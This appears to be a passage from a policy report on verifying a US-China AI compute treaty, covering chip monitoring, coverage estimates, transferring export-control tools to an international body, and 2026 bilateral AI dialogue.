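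American monitoring probably explains little of China's move to domestic chips. Beijing made domestic chips a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, seven years before the first American controls on AI chips. Those controls then gave Chinese companies a practical reason to switch. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, which suggests that the push for domestic chips comes from the government.

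The H200 case is the nearest thing to an experiment. In January 2026 the United States eased its restrictions on selling these chips to China and added more monitoring of the buyers. If denial alone had driven China's push for its own chips, China should have bought as many H200s as it could. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the sales did not appear to alter that push. Industrial policy and dislike of the monitoring could both explain this, and the case can't fully separate them. But Beijing let some companies import thousands of H200s under the new checks, so it evidently found the checks tolerable. Institute for Progress researchers expected China to restrict American chips to create demand for Huawei's, which fits the facts better than dislike of monitoring does. Monitoring has mostly given Beijing another argument for a policy it already had.

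Denying chips to China gives it a reason to make its own, while the controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many it can make. Chinese-made chips are therefore a modest problem for a treaty signed in 2027 but could be a much larger problem for one signed in the 2030s.

### How much computing power could be checked

We can roughly estimate how much of the world's AI computing power outsiders could check by multiplying each country's share by the fraction it lets them check (its acceptance rate), then adding up the results. Epoch AI's customs-based figures put 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves 18% for everyone else. The acceptance rates below are assumptions, chosen only to make the comparison clear.

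| | Share of compute | Checks on exports only | US joins, China refuses | Everyone joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| China | 10% | 10% | 0% | 70% |
| Other countries | 18% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| **World total checked** | | **12%** | **79%** | **86%** |

In the first case, for example, the total is 0.72 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.60, or about 12%. Even if BIS checked every chip outside the United States perfectly, export monitoring would reach only 28%. The largest gain comes from including American data centres. If China and all the others joined but the United States stayed out, the total would be only about 21%.

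China's own acceptance adds just seven percentage points, though the result depends on which estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power is right. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will be about 15% by 2031. With those two figures, China's acceptance would add between about 4 and 11 points.

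A treaty would need to include China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so 10% is about 1.7 million. If China pooled a tenth of those and ran them at 40% of their peak speed, it could carry out 10²⁶ operations, the Biden administration's old reporting threshold, in about 17 days. The United States would be unlikely to limit its own training runs while that was possible. A treaty therefore needs high coverage inside each of the main rivals, because a high world average can hide a complete gap in one of them.

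### Handing over the parts

Suppose the United States and China did agree to let an international body check both of them. Some of the American system could move to the new body fairly easily, and some would be of no use to it:

| Part | Who has it now | What could move | What Chinese chips would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip keys | Nvidia | A list for checking signatures | Keys that outsiders trust, or attached devices |
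| Location servers | Mainly Nvidia | Software and methods | Servers inside China |
| Registry | Nobody has a full one; BIS has shipping records | Copies of the records | Counts from Chinese factories |
| Auditors | BIS officers; no accredited private auditors yet | People, training and methods | Little that is different |
| Disputes | BIS | Almost nothing | A new procedure, as for all chips |

The new body wouldn't need to hold any secrets. The private key stays in the chip, and anyone can check the chip's signature with a public key, which is safe to share. Nvidia could give the body a list of public keys without letting anyone impersonate a chip.

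The main difficulty is that whoever installs the private keys in the chips at the factory could keep copies. If Nvidia did so, it could make a missing chip seem to be present, and China could not tell. The United States would have the same worry about keys that Huawei installed. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the private key the main security problem for location checks of this kind.

To avoid relying on untrusted suppliers, Baker and colleagues propose putting the monitoring outside the chip. Engineers from both countries would examine the network devices and power sensors together, then attach them to existing machines. In principle the approach would suit both an Ascend chip and an H100, though nobody has yet shown that it works against a state trying to cheat. It would also help with chips from Google and Amazon. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of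 the world's AI computing power, and those two companies supply much of the rest. So the security features inside Nvidia's chips, which get most of the attention in export enforcement, would probably help least in a treaty with China.

Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to set up the location servers. An international body could replace these cheaply, but it would have to put the new ones in different places. The American network has to show that a chip is outside China, so it needs servers near China's borders. A network for verifying a treaty would have to show that chips are where China and the United States have declared them, which requires servers inside both countries and network operators who don't interfere with the signals. Even then, a check accurate to 20 miles can't confirm that a chip is in a particular building, so inspectors would still have to visit.

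BIS has no complete registry of chips to hand over to another body. Its records mostly show the total shipped to a buyer, not how many chips the buyer still has. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to build a central registry of serial numbers and owners. If BIS builds one, it should record the data in a form that another body could use. It should also ask buyers at the time of sale for permission to share the data later, since confidentiality rules could otherwise block the transfer.

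The registry would have to record Chinese chips from the factory onward. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that an international body should run the database and that someone should monitor all the relevant chip factories. Outsiders currently have to infer Huawei's production from evidence such as its memory supply. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because information is so limited. American shipping records could at least show how many Nvidia chips China should be declaring, though they would miss smuggled ones.

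Auditors would be the easiest part of US monitoring to transfer to an international body, if they don't all come from American firms. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors, which it doesn't do yet. BIS could accredit firms from Singapore, Malaysia or Brazil from the beginning and publish the methods they use. The international body could then take over the list, as the IAEA built up its staff on small reactors. If BIS accredits only American firms, China will probably insist on starting again. In either case, the international body should assign auditors to data centres, because an auditor who depends on the owner for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

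A treaty would need a new procedure for disputes, because BIS now judges cases under its own rules. A treaty body would have to settle small questions quickly, such as whether a chip that has stopped responding is broken or stolen, before they become diplomatic quarrels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send in a chip that BIS picks at random. A treaty could use the same deadline for producing a missing chip, followed by an inspection and only then a vote of the members. Neither the United States nor China should be able to block the inspection alone.

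*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that chip locations are useful only with reliable international cooperation, which doesn't exist today. This is a reasonable objection to relying on location signals alone. It also applies to nearly every part of a handover, which would need cooperation that engineers can't supply.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

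*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. The dialogue took place during trade consultations, and Xinhua called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026).

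After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, their governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). According to the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The quoted passages don't mention inspection, chips or limits on either country. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

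Two months later, as of 17 November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel needs much less trust than an inspection, because each government decides what to report. The nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, 25 years before American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites under a treaty.

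The dialogue's agenda may matter more. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them and how to keep humans in charge. If the two countries ever agreed on tests, each would want to verify that the other had run them.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither side agreed to inspection in these statements, and Chinese officials heard about shared guardrails in the same week as the new remote-access rule.

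China's own proposal for an international AI body didn't include inspection either, and it set no limits to enforce. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. As China presented it that year, the organisation would help countries share technology and coordinate their rules, with special attention to the Global South. That could answer complaints about access to technology and might give developing countries a stronger voice than they have at BIS.

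Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other Chinese researchers joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western colleagues in Venice in signing a statement that called for research on ways for states to check safety claims made by AI developers and possibly by other states. In July 2025 a statement from a Shanghai meeting in the same series called for red lines that the world could verify. The signatories don't speak for Beijing, and supporting research on verification falls far short of accepting inspections. Still, the statements show that respected people in China can discuss verification as a safety measure and not just as an American trick.

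A joint trial would be a modest next step for the dialogue. Baker and colleagues recommend piloting the tools and trying to break them before anyone relies on them. The two governments could each offer a few hundred older chips, H100s in the United States and Ascend 910Cs in China, and attach the same jointly examined sensors to both. The chips would train a small model whose code and data were already public, so neither side would have secrets to protect. Each country's engineers would try to run another job on their own machines without the other side noticing.
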